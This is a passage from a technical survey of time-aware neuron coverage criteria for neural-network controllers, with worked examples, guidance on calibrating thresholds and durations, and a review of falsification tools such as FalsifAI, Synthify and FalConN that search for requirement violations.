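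| Longest unbroken fall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A zero means that the neuron met the condition only at single samples. For the "longest" rows, the coverage for any Δ is the share of neurons with a value of at least Δ. For the two "shortest" rows, it is the share with a value of at most Δ. The first three rows also give the instant coverages, which are the shares of neurons with any entry other than "never".

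The program computes the table in one pass through the log. For the "longest" rows, it keeps a start time for each neuron and resets it whenever the condition fails. For the "shortest" rows, it compares each output with the earlier ones, which still takes little computation for a run of 500 executions.

The table also includes the case where Δ is shorter than the control period, so each window contains only one sample. Timed coverage then equals instant coverage, and positive and negative differential coverage drop to 0% because there are no two moments to compare. Both monotonic coverages rise to 100% because the corrected formula has no pairs to check and is therefore true of every neuron. These figures are meaningless, so a program should reject such a Δ.

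### Adding up several runs

A test suite consists of many runs, and the tester wants one figure for all of them. For any of the eight criteria, write Θ(n, x) for the statement that neuron n meets the condition in run x. The coverage of a test suite T is then:

coverage(T) = |{n ∈ N : ∃ x ∈ T with Θ(n, x)}| / |N|

The numerator is the number of neurons that at least one run covers, and |N| is the number of neurons in the network. Xie and colleagues give formulas of this form for their versions of the two instant criteria, taking the union over tests and time steps.

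The tester must keep a list of the neurons covered in each run, because the total coverage can't be calculated from the percentages alone. In the example, the timed neuron coverage for h = 0.5 and Δ = 1 s is 50%, with A and C covered. If a second run also covers 50%, the total stays at 50% if the covered neurons are A and C again, but rises to 100% if they are B and D. Averaging the two runs would give 50% in both cases.

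Each window must also lie within a single run. If a file contains the logs of two runs back to back, a neuron that is active for the last 0.6 s of the first run and the first 0.6 s of the second can appear to have been active for more than a second, even though the simulator restarted the car in between.

Counting neurons in this way has three properties that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, regard as essential for a coverage criterion. Adding tests never lowers the figure, the order of the tests doesn't matter, and the maximum is known. They examine a criterion that lacks some of these properties, NLC (2023), which measures how widely the outputs in a layer spread. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The inventors of NLC proposed updating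 the figure only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the final value by up to 10.42%. Criteria that use a threshold or a rank avoid the problem, because a neuron that has met the condition once remains counted.

Coverage measured against a threshold can reach its maximum early. Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 tests for the language model LLaMA2-7B, first from questions of a single category and then from all categories. Instant coverage was 91% for the single-category tests and 99.6% for the broader ones, which left little room to tell them apart. "Frequent" coverage rose from 70% to 78%, and top-k coverage from 19% to 32%. Similarly, a controller run gives each neuron hundreds of chances to exceed the threshold once, whereas a condition that must hold over consecutive executions is harder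 to meet by chance.

Coverage can't always reach 100%, however. Apart from ties, only one neuron can lead a layer at a time. A 50-second cruise control run has 500 executions, and a neuron must lead for 51 of them to lead for 5 s. At most nine neurons can do this in one run, which limits timed top-1 coverage of a 20-neuron layer to 45%. A low figure for one run therefore doesn't mean the run was a poor test, and further runs can cover other neurons. Some neurons may also be unable to meet a condition under any input the plant can produce.

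### The denominator

N should contain only the hidden neurons. The output layer of a cruise control network has a single neuron, which is always the highest in its layer, so including it would count one neuron as covered whatever the test inputs are. In a network of 100 hidden neurons, this adds about one percentage point to a coverage near zero. It would add about six points in the smallest network that Lyu and colleagues tested, a water tank controller with 15 hidden neurons.

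The formula also pools all layers before dividing. Averaging the layers' separate percentages can give a different result when the layers differ in size. If a run covers all 10 neurons of one layer and 15 of the 30 in the next, the pooled coverage is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, while the average is 75%. The pooled figure is standard, but the separate percentages are worth keeping because they show whether the uncovered neurons are all in the same layer.

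### Shuffling the executions

Reordering the inputs has no effect on the original neuron coverage. One can test the eight new criteria for the same weakness by shuffling the columns of the example. Take the executions in the order 0, 1, 2, 2.5, 0.5, 1.5 and treat them as if they had happened every half second:

| New time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
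| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

No real run would look like this. The shuffled table is only a way to find out what the formulas respond to.

| Measure | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, h = 0.5 | 75% (A, B, C) | 75% (A, B, C) |
| Instant top-1 | 50% (A, B) | 50% (A, B) |
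| Timed, h = 0.5, 1 s | 50% (A, C) | 25% (A) |
| Timed top-1, 0.5 s | 25% (A) | 50% (A, B) |
| Positive differential, h = 0.4, 0.5 s | 25% (B) | 25% (B) |
| Negative differential, h = 0.4, 0.5 s | 25% (B) | 25% (C) |
| Monotonic increase, 1 s | 50% (A, C) | 50% (B, C) |
| Monotonic decrease, 1 s | 0% | 50% (A, C) |

No shuffle can change the instant measures, because their formulas depend only on whether a suitable moment exists. Two of the eight "time-aware" criteria therefore don't depend on order. Timed top-1 coverage doubles because the two moments at which B leads are now adjacent. Timed neuron coverage falls because the shuffle breaks up the three high samples of C.

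In the differential rows, negative differential coverage is 25% in both orders, but it comes from neuron B in one and neuron C in the other. A tester who recorded only the percentage would miss the effect of the order.

Reversing the run in time leaves the timed measures unchanged, because a neuron that stays above the threshold for 1 s does so in either direction. Rises become falls, however, so positive and negative differential coverage swap values, as do monotonic increase and monotonic decrease coverage. In the example, monotonic increase coverage for 1 s would go from 50% to 0%. The timed criteria therefore depend on duration but not on direction, and only the four differential criteria depend on both.

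The eight measures are consistent with Kim and colleagues' requirement that the order of the tests shouldn't matter. For a controller, one test is a whole run, so reordering the runs in a suite doesn't change any of the eight values. Reordering the executions within a run creates a different test.

### How coverage changes with the duration

Since "coverage for Δ = 1 s" and "coverage for Δ = 0.5 s" are different measures, it helps to know which is the harder one to satisfy. For the example:

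| Measure | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed, h = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Timed top-1 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Timed top-2 | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Monotonic increase | 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Monotonic decrease | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive differential, h = 0.4 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Negative differential, h = 0.4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Timed and monotonic coverage never increase as Δ grows, because a neuron that stays above the threshold for 2 s also stays above it for 1 s, and a rise that lasts 2 s contains one that lasts 1 s.

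By contrast, a longer window makes positive and negative differential coverage easier to achieve, because the neuron has more time to change by the required amount. C needs 1.5 s to rise by more than 0.4, since over 1 s it rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which is exactly 0.4. The only exception is a Δ longer than the run, where no window fits and the printed formulas give 0%.

A large interval Δ generally makes the timed and monotonic criteria too strict, so they are seldom satisfied. Lyu and colleagues remark that this holds for the criteria in general, but a large Δ makes the positive and negative differential criteria easier to meet, so shortening it would make them harder to meet.

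The monotonic criteria become trivial at short durations. In the example, every neuron, even D with its changes of 0.1, rises at least once and falls at least once between neighbouring samples, so both coverages for 0.5 s are 100%.

### Which criteria imply which

A neuron that meets certain criteria must also meet others. By definition, timed neuron coverage implies instant neuron coverage for the same h, and timed top-k coverage implies instant top-k coverage for the same k. If a timed figure is higher than the corresponding instant figure, the program therefore has an error. A neuron in the top k is also in the top k + 1, and one that exceeds a threshold exceeds every lower threshold.

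Thresholds and ranks have no such link. C rises above 0.5 but never has the highest output in the layer. B is among the two highest neurons at the start, with an output of only 0.2. A neuron that stays above the threshold for a long time also does not necessarily stay in first place for long. A is above 0.5 for the entire run, but it loses first place to B twice.

Monotonic increase and positive differential coverage also differ, even though both concern rising outputs. A rises steadily for 1 s but only by 0.2, so it doesn't satisfy positive differential coverage when the required rise is more than 0.4. B rises by 0.65 in half a second but never rises twice in a row. With h = 0, positive differential coverage is the same as monotonic increase over a single control period, whatever Δ is. Any rise is then enough, and an output that is higher at a later moment than at an earlier one must have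 risen between some pair of neighbouring samples.

Lyu and colleagues found in their experiments on locating faulty neurons that positive differential activation gave the best results and instant activation came second. They explain that the two are similar, and that positive differential activation "to some extent" subsumes instant activation.

Neuron A is a counterexample if this means that positive differential activation picks up every neuron that instant activation does. With h = 0.4 for both criteria, A exceeds the threshold at all six samples, but its output never rises by more than 0.2, however long the window is. Positive differential coverage therefore misses a neuron whose output is high but nearly constant, and in a controller that neuron may be the one that keeps the braking too weak for ten seconds.

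In software testing, "subsumes" usually has the opposite meaning. One criterion subsumes another if every test suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. In that sense the remark is correct for ReLU neurons. Their outputs are never negative, so an output that rises by more than 0.4 must end above 0.4. The remark doesn't hold for activation functions with negative outputs, such as tanh. A tanh neuron whose output goes from −0.5 to 0.1 rises by 0.6 but stays below a threshold of 0.4.

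The practical difference between the two criteria also depends on h. As h approaches 0, even small fluctuations count as rises, and nearly every active neuron meets both conditions. With h = 0, all four neurons, including A, qualify for positive differential coverage.

However, the implication can't explain the good results of positive differential activation. Negative differential activation also implies instant activation, since a ReLU neuron whose output falls by more than 0.4 must have started above 0.4, yet that measure was among the worst of the eight in the same experiments.

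## Choosing the threshold, the rank and the duration

A coverage figure depends on the settings as well as the tests. Usman and colleagues found that the same test images covered 99% of the neurons in ResNet20, an image classifier, at a threshold of 0.5 and 14% at 0.75. Each of the eight time-aware criteria needs a threshold h, a rank k or a duration Δ, and four need two of these. A tester should derive the settings from the controller and the plant, and fix them before comparing test suites.

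### Calibrating on pilot runs

The first step is to run pilot simulations to see how large the neurons' outputs get. The input signals should span the whole allowed range, because a network that has only followed a lead car at a steady speed, for example, will have produced a narrow range of outputs. Lyu and colleagues sampled 100 input signals uniformly for each system. They recommend recording the lowest and highest neuron output across all runs and setting the threshold h between them.

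They take this range from the test suite they then analyse, which is fine when there is only one suite. A tester who compares two suites needs one set of pilot runs for both. Otherwise each suite gets its own threshold, and the suite with the more extreme runs gets a higher one.

The highest recorded output is unstable. Suppose a tester makes 20 pilot runs and 80 test runs with inputs from the same distribution. A neuron's highest output over all 100 runs is equally likely to occur in any of them, so there is an 80% chance that a test run exceeds the pilot maximum. *K-SNAC* (Woo, Shin and colleagues) makes this argument against a criterion for classifiers that counts a neuron only if its output exceeds its highest value on the training data. Scores on that criterion had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of test images. Replacing the maximum with the neuron's mean plus a fixed number of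 standard deviations reduced the correlation to between 0.14 and 0.20. The paper does not show that the new threshold helps to find more faults. For a controller, a simple precaution is to use the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded outputs instead of the extremes, so that one odd execution can't change h.

A single range for the whole network has another weakness, which Ma and colleagues pointed out in the original neuron coverage. A common threshold can make it impossible to cover a neuron whose outputs are always small. Suppose the outputs in a network go up to 4 and h is 5% of that, or 0.2. A neuron whose output never exceeds 0.08 will never count as covered, even if its outgoing weight is 25 and it can change the acceleration by 2 m/s².

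Giving each neuron its own range solves this problem but makes instant neuron coverage useless, because every neuron whose output varies reaches the top of its range during the pilot runs and is therefore covered from the start. Separate ranges are better suited to the timed and differential criteria. Even with those criteria, a neuron whose output only varies between 0.500 and 0.501 will appear as active as any other, so the tester should set a minimum width for the range.

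For the positive and negative differential criteria, h is the size of a change, so it should be a share of the range's width rather than a value within the range. The distinction matters when outputs can be negative. If they run from −1 to 1, h should be 5% of the width, which is 0.1. The value 5% of the way up the range is −0.9, and with that threshold a neuron whose output falls by 0.5 would meet the positive criterion.

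The rank k depends on the width of the layer. Without ties, a single execution puts exactly k neurons of each layer in the top k, so coverage starts at k divided by the layer width. With k = 3, that is 60% in a layer of five neurons and 15% in a layer of twenty. Lyu and colleagues tried ranks 1 to 3 for layers of five neurons, 2 to 4 for layers of ten and 3 to 5 for layers of fifteen. They also suggest a higher k when the outputs in a layer are more spread out.

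The choice of duration Δ depends on how fast the plant responds. A tester can measure this by suddenly changing the control action in the simulator and timing the response. In the MathWorks car model, which has a half-second lag, the acceleration completes 63% of its change after 0.5 s, 86% after 1 s and 95% after 1.5 s. A neuron therefore hardly affects the car's acceleration if it is active for only 0.1 s, but can have nearly its full effect if it is active for 1.5 s.

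The last step is to convert Δ into a whole number of control periods. If the controller executes every 0.1 s, a duration of 0.5 s is five periods, so the window contains six samples. If Δ is not a multiple of the period, the tester should round up for the timed and monotonic criteria, so that the condition lasts at least as long as intended, and round down for the positive and negative differential criteria, so that the change happens within the intended time. The program should then count in whole periods, because in floating-point arithmetic 0.3 divided by 0.1 is slightly below 3, and truncating the result makes the window one period too short.

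### How the settings compared in Tactical

Lyu and colleagues systematically compared settings for Tactical, their method of tracing failures to neurons. They created faulty controllers by altering weights in working ones, then checked how well each setting helped to find the altered neurons. This part of the study used 716 faulty controllers, of which 111 had one altered weight, 355 had two and 250 had three.

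They set the threshold h to 0%, 5% and 10% of the neuron output range, arguing that few neurons would exceed a higher threshold. They set the duration Δ to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 s for all four plants, because the plants all change their behaviour within about a second. With three values per parameter, the four criteria with one parameter gave 12 variants and the four with two gave 36, or 48 in total.

| Criterion | Best setting | Runner-up | Lead over runner-up |
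|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | h at 0% | h at 5% | medium |
| Instant top-k | smallest k | largest k | small |
| Timed | h at 0%, 0.5 s | h at 0%, 1 s | medium |
| Timed top-k | middle k, 1 s | middle k, 0.5 s | small |
| Positive differential | h at 0%, 1.5 s | h at 0%, 0.5 s | small |
| Negative differential | h at 0%, 0.5 s | h at 0%, 1 s | medium |
| Monotonic increase | 0.5 s | 1 s | medium |
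| Monotonic decrease | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | medium |

The lowest threshold performed best for all four criteria that have one, and the shortest duration, 0.5 s, performed best for four of the six criteria. For the other two, timed top-k and positive differential, a longer duration did better, but the average difference was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, so 0.5 s is a reasonable starting point for them too.

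Lyu and colleagues attribute the results to strict criteria marking too few neurons, but the shortest duration also performed clearly best for negative differential activation, where it is the strictest setting. Most of the best-performing durations are at the edge of the tested range, so the best duration may be below 0.5 s for some criteria and above 1.5 s for positive differential activation.

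These settings are the best for locating faults, but they may not be good for judging whether a test suite is adequate. To locate a fault, a criterion has to distinguish between runs, and it does this well if a neuron meets the condition in about half of them. Suite coverage counts a neuron as covered once it has met the condition in any run. If every neuron has a 50% chance of meeting the condition in each run, the expected coverage is 97% after five runs, and the other 95 runs in a suite of 100 can add almost nothing. If the chance is 5%, expected coverage is about 23% after five runs and 99% after 100. Testers comparing suites will therefore often need a higher threshold or a longer duration than those in the table.

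### A threshold at the bottom of the range

The meaning of "0% of the range" depends on the activation function. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 whenever it is off, so the bottom of its range is almost always 0. A 0% threshold therefore separates neurons that switch on from neurons that stay off. An output of 0.0001 counts as much as an output of 3, but the criterion still distinguishes between neurons as long as some of them are off.

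The sigmoid function gives outputs between 0 and 1, and tanh gives outputs between −1 and 1. Neither normally reaches its lower limit, so the bottom of the observed range is the lowest value that any neuron produced, such as 0.002 or −0.98. If the threshold is set there, almost every neuron is above it almost all the time, so instant and timed coverage are close to 100% after one run and don't separate the neurons. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that neuron coverage was designed mainly for ReLU networks but is easy to adapt to other functions. Adapting it mainly means moving the threshold. For tanh, a more sensible starting threshold is 0, which is near the middle of the range.

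Lyu and colleagues don't state which activation functions their networks use, but their results show that the lowest threshold distinguished between neurons in most of the networks. Their score summarises how many altered neurons appear on shortlists of up to a fifth of the network, and picking neurons at random scores about 0.10. On one fuel controller, instant activation scored 0.27. That score would be very unlikely if every neuron had counted as active in every run, because the method would have had no basis for ranking them.

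This may have happened on the larger of two steam condenser networks. Instant, positive differential and negative differential activation all scored 0.0997 there, and timed activation scored 0.1011, while the two top-k criteria scored about 0.17. Identical scores at chance level suggest that every neuron got the same result in every run. That could happen if neuron outputs can be negative, or if the neurons are ReLUs that all switch on, rise and fall at some point in each run. Rank still separated the neurons because only a few can be in the top k at once.

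### Signs of bad settings

The easiest check is to plot coverage against the number of runs. If the curve reaches its maximum after a few runs, a small suite scores as high as a large one. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes an extreme case where 25 randomly picked images of handwritten digits, with slight adjustments for inactive neurons, were enough for complete neuron coverage.

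When a coverage curve stays near zero, the tester can look for the cause by relaxing one setting at a time. If timed coverage is 3% and instant coverage with the same threshold is 80%, Δ is too long. If both are low, h is probably too high. If lowering h doesn't help, the neurons may be inactive. Usman and colleagues tested TinyTaxiNet, a small network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway. Coverage was 67.65% with a threshold of either 0.2 or 0, so about a third of the neurons produced no positive output on any of the 7,386 test images. Such a result reflects the network or the tests, and the tester shouldn't adjust the settings just to raise the coverage.

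The most misleading sign is a ranking that changes with the settings, because each figure looks reasonable on its own. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured ten image classifiers at five thresholds. Three of them show the pattern:

| Network | h = 0.3 | h = 0.45 | h = 0.6 | h = 0.75 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
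| LeNet, 7 layers | 83% | 77% | 71% | 67% | 64% |
| ResNet, 21 layers | 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 75% | 43% |
| ResNet, 54 layers | 99.95% | 98% | 84% | 59% | 20% |

The deepest network is first at 0.3 and last at 0.9, and the two ResNets swap order between 0.45 and 0.6. The table compares networks, but the order of test suites can change in the same way. For example, a controller might have ten neurons. In a suite of steady drives, five neurons stay above the threshold for 3 s and the others never for more than 0.3 s. In a suite of stop-and-go drives, nine neurons stay above it for between 0.6 and 0.9 s and the tenth for 0.2 s. The steady suite covers 50% of the neurons whether Δ is 0.5 s or 1 s, while the stop-and-go suite covers 90% at 0.5 s and none at 1 s.

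Both results are correct, since the first suite exercises long activations of a few neurons and the second exercises short activations of many. A single figure doesn't show this difference, so testers should report coverage over a range of settings. Five thresholds and four durations give 20 figures per criterion, and the tester can compute all of them from the same logs without another simulation. The choice of settings doesn't affect the conclusion if one suite leads throughout, but if the order changes, testers should report the settings where it does.

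The tester should also choose the range before seeing the results, because almost any suite will look good in one of the 48 variants. Lyu and colleagues took a similar precaution by choosing the settings on the 716 faulty controllers and then evaluating the method on 2,788 others.

### When to calibrate again

A threshold that suits one network may not suit another, even if both control the same car. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its output ten times larger but leaves its effect on the next layer unchanged, so the network computes the same accelerations. If the neuron's highest output was 0.2, it is now 2, and with h = 0.5 the neuron changes from uncovered to covered. Its rank in the layer can change too. Only the monotonic criteria and thresholds of exactly 0 are unaffected by this rescaling.

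Retraining changes both the scale of many neurons and what they do. The seventh neuron of the new network may be unrelated to the seventh neuron of the old one, so the list of covered neurons and the coverage percentage are both outdated. The new controller also acts differently, so it receives different inputs. The tester therefore has to repeat the pilot runs, recompute h and run the suite again. The same applies to a new plant, and the code published with *FalsifAI* has a separate configuration file for each plant.

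Changing the control period affects the coverage figures even if Δ stays the same in seconds. A 0.5 s window contains six samples at one execution every 0.1 s and eleven at one every 0.05 s, which gives a brief dip more chances to interrupt an activation. The monotonic criteria are the most sensitive. Suppose a neuron's outputs are independent noise. Six consecutive values are in rising order with a probability of 1 in 720, and a 50-second run contains almost 500 such windows, so about 45% of such neurons would count as steadily increasing in a single run. For eleven values, the probability is 1 in 40 million and the coverage is practically zero. Real outputs are much smoother, but noisy sensors make them less so.

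Conversely, with a slower controller, a window can contain only one sample. This happens with Δ = 0.5 s in the collision-avoidance system that issues one advisory per second. Lyu and colleagues give their durations in seconds but don't give the control periods, so a tester who uses their 0.5 s can't assume that the window contains as many executions as theirs did.

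## Using coverage to search for requirement violations

Once the settings are fixed, a tester can also use coverage to decide which input signal to simulate next. The purpose is falsification, a search for an input signal that makes the system violate its requirement. A violating run has negative robustness, so the search becomes a minimisation problem:

minimise ρ(φ, M(u)) over all allowed input signals u

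Here φ is the requirement and M(u) is the run that the simulator produces for the signal u. The search stops at the first negative value. If it finds none, signals it didn't try may still violate φ.

Classic tools treat the system as a black box. They simulate it on an input signal, compute the robustness and use the result to choose the next signal. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) points out that robustness is neither smooth nor convex because its formula contains nested minima and maxima. The tools therefore rely on methods that only compare robustness values and need no derivatives.

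### How a search gets stuck

Suppose the lead car brakes twice and the tester varies only the pause between the two manoeuvres. The gap must never fall below 10 m. These robustness values are imaginary:

| Pause (s) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness (m) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

When the pause between the two brakings is short, the ego car is still slow from the first when the second begins. After a 7 s pause, it is speeding up again and fails to handle the second braking.

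A simple search tries the two neighbouring pauses and moves to the one with the lower robustness. From 3 s, it moves to 2 s and stops at a local minimum, with a robustness of 2.2 m, because both neighbours have higher robustness. From 5 s, it moves to 6 s and then to 7 s, where it finds the violation. Every start from 1 to 4 s ends at 2 s, and every start from 5 to 8 s ends at the violation.

A common remedy is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse signal. If the robustness rises by d, it accepts the new signal with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a temperature that the search gradually lowers. To leave the local minimum at 2 s, the search has to accept a rise of 0.4 and then one of 0.8. The probability of accepting both is 9% at T = 0.5 but six in a million at T = 0.1.

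Another remedy is to start again from a random signal. Half of all starts lead to the violation here, so four random starts would succeed with a probability of 94%. Real input signals have more parameters, however, and only a tiny share of starts may lead to a violation. If the share is 1%, the tester needs 69 starts for an even chance of success, which takes nearly 1,400 simulations at 20 per start.

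Coverage can help choose the starting points for the descent. Suppose one neuron stays above its threshold for 0.5 s only when the ego car speeds up between the two brakings, which requires a pause of at least 5 s. The signal with a 5 s pause has a robustness of 2.9 m, worse than the 2.2 m already found, so a search guided only by robustness would discard it. A search that also measures timed neuron coverage keeps the signal because it covers a new neuron, and the descent from that signal reaches a pause of 7 s.

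The example works because the neuron's behaviour changes close to the boundary between the two valleys. If the neuron responded to any pause of at least 3 s, the search would keep the 3 s signal and descend to 2 s again. Whether real neurons tend to mark useful boundaries is an empirical question.

### The two loops of FalsifAI

FalsifAI uses coverage to guide its search for violations. Lyu describes an outer loop that explores by generating signals that raise one of the eight coverage measures, and an inner loop that looks for violations near those signals by minimising robustness. According to Guo and colleagues, the outer loop keeps its seed signals in a first-in, first-out queue.

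In simplified form, the procedure is as follows. The rule for an empty queue is an addition to make the pseudocode complete.

```
queue ← a few random input signals
covered ← empty set
while simulations remain:
    seed ← remove the first signal from queue
           (or draw a random signal if queue is empty)
    for each variation u of seed:                 # outer loop
        simulate the system on u
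        if robustness(u) < 0: return u
        if u covers a neuron that is not in covered:
            add the neurons that u covers to covered
            add u to the end of queue
            v ← best signal from a descent near u  # inner loop
            if robustness(v) < 0: return v
return "no violation found"
```

The search computes robustness from each simulation's plant signals and coverage from its log of neuron outputs. It uses coverage only to choose where a descent begins, and the descent then uses only robustness. New seeds join the end of the queue, so the search returns to older seeds before it uses the newest one.

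Coverage settings that are too loose or too strict do more harm during a search than when evaluating a finished test suite. If coverage stops rising or never starts, only robustness guides the search.

Exploring also uses up simulations. With a budget of 100 simulations and 20 per descent, the search can examine at most five starting points, and fewer after counting the simulations used on variations that didn't raise coverage. On an easy problem, using the whole budget for descents would work better.

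### How FalsifAI performed

The journal article on *FalsifAI* evaluates it on three systems (cruise control, fuel control and a power converter) with six requirements, 18 networks and more than 12,000 runs. The team compared it with two established falsification toolboxes, Breach and S-TaLiRo, which do not use information from the neurons. They also tested a variant, Fal_Inp, designed to cover the space of input signals instead of the neurons.

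Lyu charts the number of successes out of 30 attempts for six cruise control networks but doesn't print the rates. He reports that FalsifAI significantly outperformed Breach and S-TaLiRo and did about as well as Fal_Inp or better. In their poster, the *FalsifAI* team confirm that FalsifAI did not always beat Fal_Inp, but they conclude that overall the eight criteria guide the search better than input-space coverage does.

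The comparison with Fal_Inp is more informative. FalsifAI spreads out its starting points and uses neuron activity, while Breach and S-TaLiRo do neither. Fal_Inp also spreads out its starting points but needs no access to the network. If Fal_Inp does nearly as well as FalsifAI, most of the gain over the older tools comes from spreading out the starting points, and neuron activity adds only a little. Thirty attempts are too few to measure a small difference. If two methods each have a 73% chance of success per attempt, their results will differ by four or more successes out of 30 in about three comparisons out of ten.

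The poster also lists a number of benchmarks for each type of guidance: five for timed top-k coverage, four each for timed neuron coverage and positive differential coverage, three for each of the instant criteria, two for each of the remaining criteria, and one for input-space coverage. It doesn't define what a criterion had to achieve for a benchmark to count. A benchmark might count if the criterion had the highest success rate on it, or if the criterion beat some other criterion by a significant margin. Until this is clear, the counts are not a basis for choosing one criterion over another.

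There appears to be no independent replication, although the code for *FalsifAI* is public and includes models, configuration files and a separate program for each criterion, so another group could attempt one. Later papers have mostly compared their tools with older ones. *Mosaic* (2023), which guides its search with an abstract model of the system, had the best result on 13 of 16 problems with neural and other learned controllers, with 30 attempts per method. It was compared with Breach, random search and a variant of Mosaic that explores at random, but not with FalsifAI. On some problems, according to the results page *rq3 falsification*, the variant with random exploration did better than the full method, so, as with Fal_Inp, a simple way of spreading the starting points was sometimes enough.

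### Replacing the network with a cheap program

Synthify, a tool by Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, addresses a different problem, the time it takes to execute the network. In one self-driving example, the network accounted for 79% of the running time of a conventional search. Synthify replaces the network during the search with a proxy program consisting of linear formulas. For the self-driving car, which has to follow the centre line of a road, the proxy is:

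steering = 0.207 × heading angle − 0.313 × distance from the centre line − 0.272

To find these coefficients, Synthify starts with random values, tries many small changes and moves towards those that bring the proxy's outputs closer to the network's. It then uses simulated annealing to search for violations, with the proxy controlling the simulated car. When it finds one, it repeats the run with the real network. If this run also violates the requirement, Synthify reports the violation. If not, it uses the failed example to adjust the coefficients and continues searching.

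Synthify also splits a requirement such as "the angle and the distance must both stay within limits" into its parts and tries to violate one part at a time. It picks the part at random 90% of the time and otherwise picks the one with the lowest robustness so far. A search on the whole requirement tends to violate the easiest part repeatedly. In the self-driving example, the conventional search violated both limits on the angle but neither limit on the distance.

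Shi and colleagues tested Synthify on eight systems whose networks were trained by reinforcement learning and contained 440 to 1,200 neurons. They compared it with PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, and repeated every experiment ten times.

| Average result | PSY-TaLiRo | Synthify |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over 50 trials (8 systems) | 54.5% | 100% |
| Violations found in 10 minutes (8 systems) | 42 | 330 |
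| Time per violation (5 systems) | 33.2 s | 2.6 s |
| Share of sub-requirements violated (8 systems) | 35.3% | 83.9% |

The results behind these averages varied widely between systems. PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in at least 96% of trials on four systems, in 42% on a platoon of four cars and in none on the other three. The 12.8-fold speedup in time per violation comes largely from the platoon, where Synthify was 129 times faster. On the other four systems in that row, the average time fell from 9.2 s to 3.0 s, a threefold speedup.

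The proxy improved the success rate as well as the speed. When Shi and colleagues removed it, the success rate fell to 51.7%, about the level of PSY-TaLiRo. The proxy may help because a linear controller is easier to push into a violation than the network it imitates, and many of these violations also occur with the real network. The proxy's outputs differed from the network's by 19% of their range on average, but the search ran into only about two false violations per system. When Shi and colleagues instead removed the random choice of sub-requirement, the success rate stayed at 100%, but the share of sub-requirements violated fell from 83.9% to 46.0%.

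The possible speedup depends on the network's share of the running time. If that share is 79%, even a proxy that takes no time can make the search at most 4.7 times faster, and the measured speedup on the self-driving car was threefold. If a small network accounts for 10% of the time and the plant's physics for the rest, the search can be at most 1.1 times faster. The 100-neuron cruise control network is probably closer to the second case.

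### Learning a model of the whole system

Unlike a proxy, a surrogate model replaces both the plant and the controller. The tool simulates the real system a few times, fits a fast model to the results, searches the model for a violation and tests that violation on the real system. If the violation does not occur there, the tool uses the new run to improve the model and searches again. This approach makes sense when each simulation takes minutes or hours.

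In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) searched for requirement violations in the competition's levitating magnet. Their tool, FalConN, trains a neural network to predict how fast the magnet's state changes, then searches for a compact formula that approximates the network. Because the formula is explicit, a numerical solver can compute derivatives and use them to find an input signal that makes the robustness as low as possible. FalConN also replaces the sharp minima and maxima in the robustness formula with smooth approximations so that the solver can differentiate it.

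FalConN made ten attempts to violate each of three requirements, with up to ten experiments on the real system per attempt. On two versions of the recovery requirement, it always found a violation within four rounds. On the third requirement, which specifies how the magnet must settle in the first 3 s, it succeeded in six of ten attempts and needed 4.8 experiments on average. Kötz and colleagues did not count violations from solver runs that failed to converge, which makes these figures stricter than they would otherwise be.

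The comparison uses other tools' results from the 2024 competition, whose rules require at least 3 s between jumps in the magnet's reference position, or allow only three constant segments. FalConN's signals could vary freely within the allowed range of positions, and its counterexamples change the reference rapidly. A magnet can't settle around a position that keeps changing, so part of FalConN's advantage on the recovery requirements may come from the looser input rules.

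FReaK, another surrogate tool, also uses reachability analysis, which computes all the states that a model can reach from its starting states. FReaK fits a model with linear dynamics, computes its reachable states and uses a solver to find the trajectory with the lowest robustness among them. *RampoNN* (2025) also uses reachability to guide falsification, on the grounds that test generators that mutate inputs can waste time on regions that the software cannot process or the plant cannot physically reach. A search guided by coverage may similarly waste simulations trying to activate neurons that no physically possible run can activate.

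*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents two surrogate-based methods, both implemented in the tool FlexiFal. The first trains a neural network to imitate the system and applies existing attacks on neural networks to it. The second trains a decision tree to predict robustness from the input parameters, without modelling the system's motion, and uses the tree to find parameter ranges that lead to low robustness.

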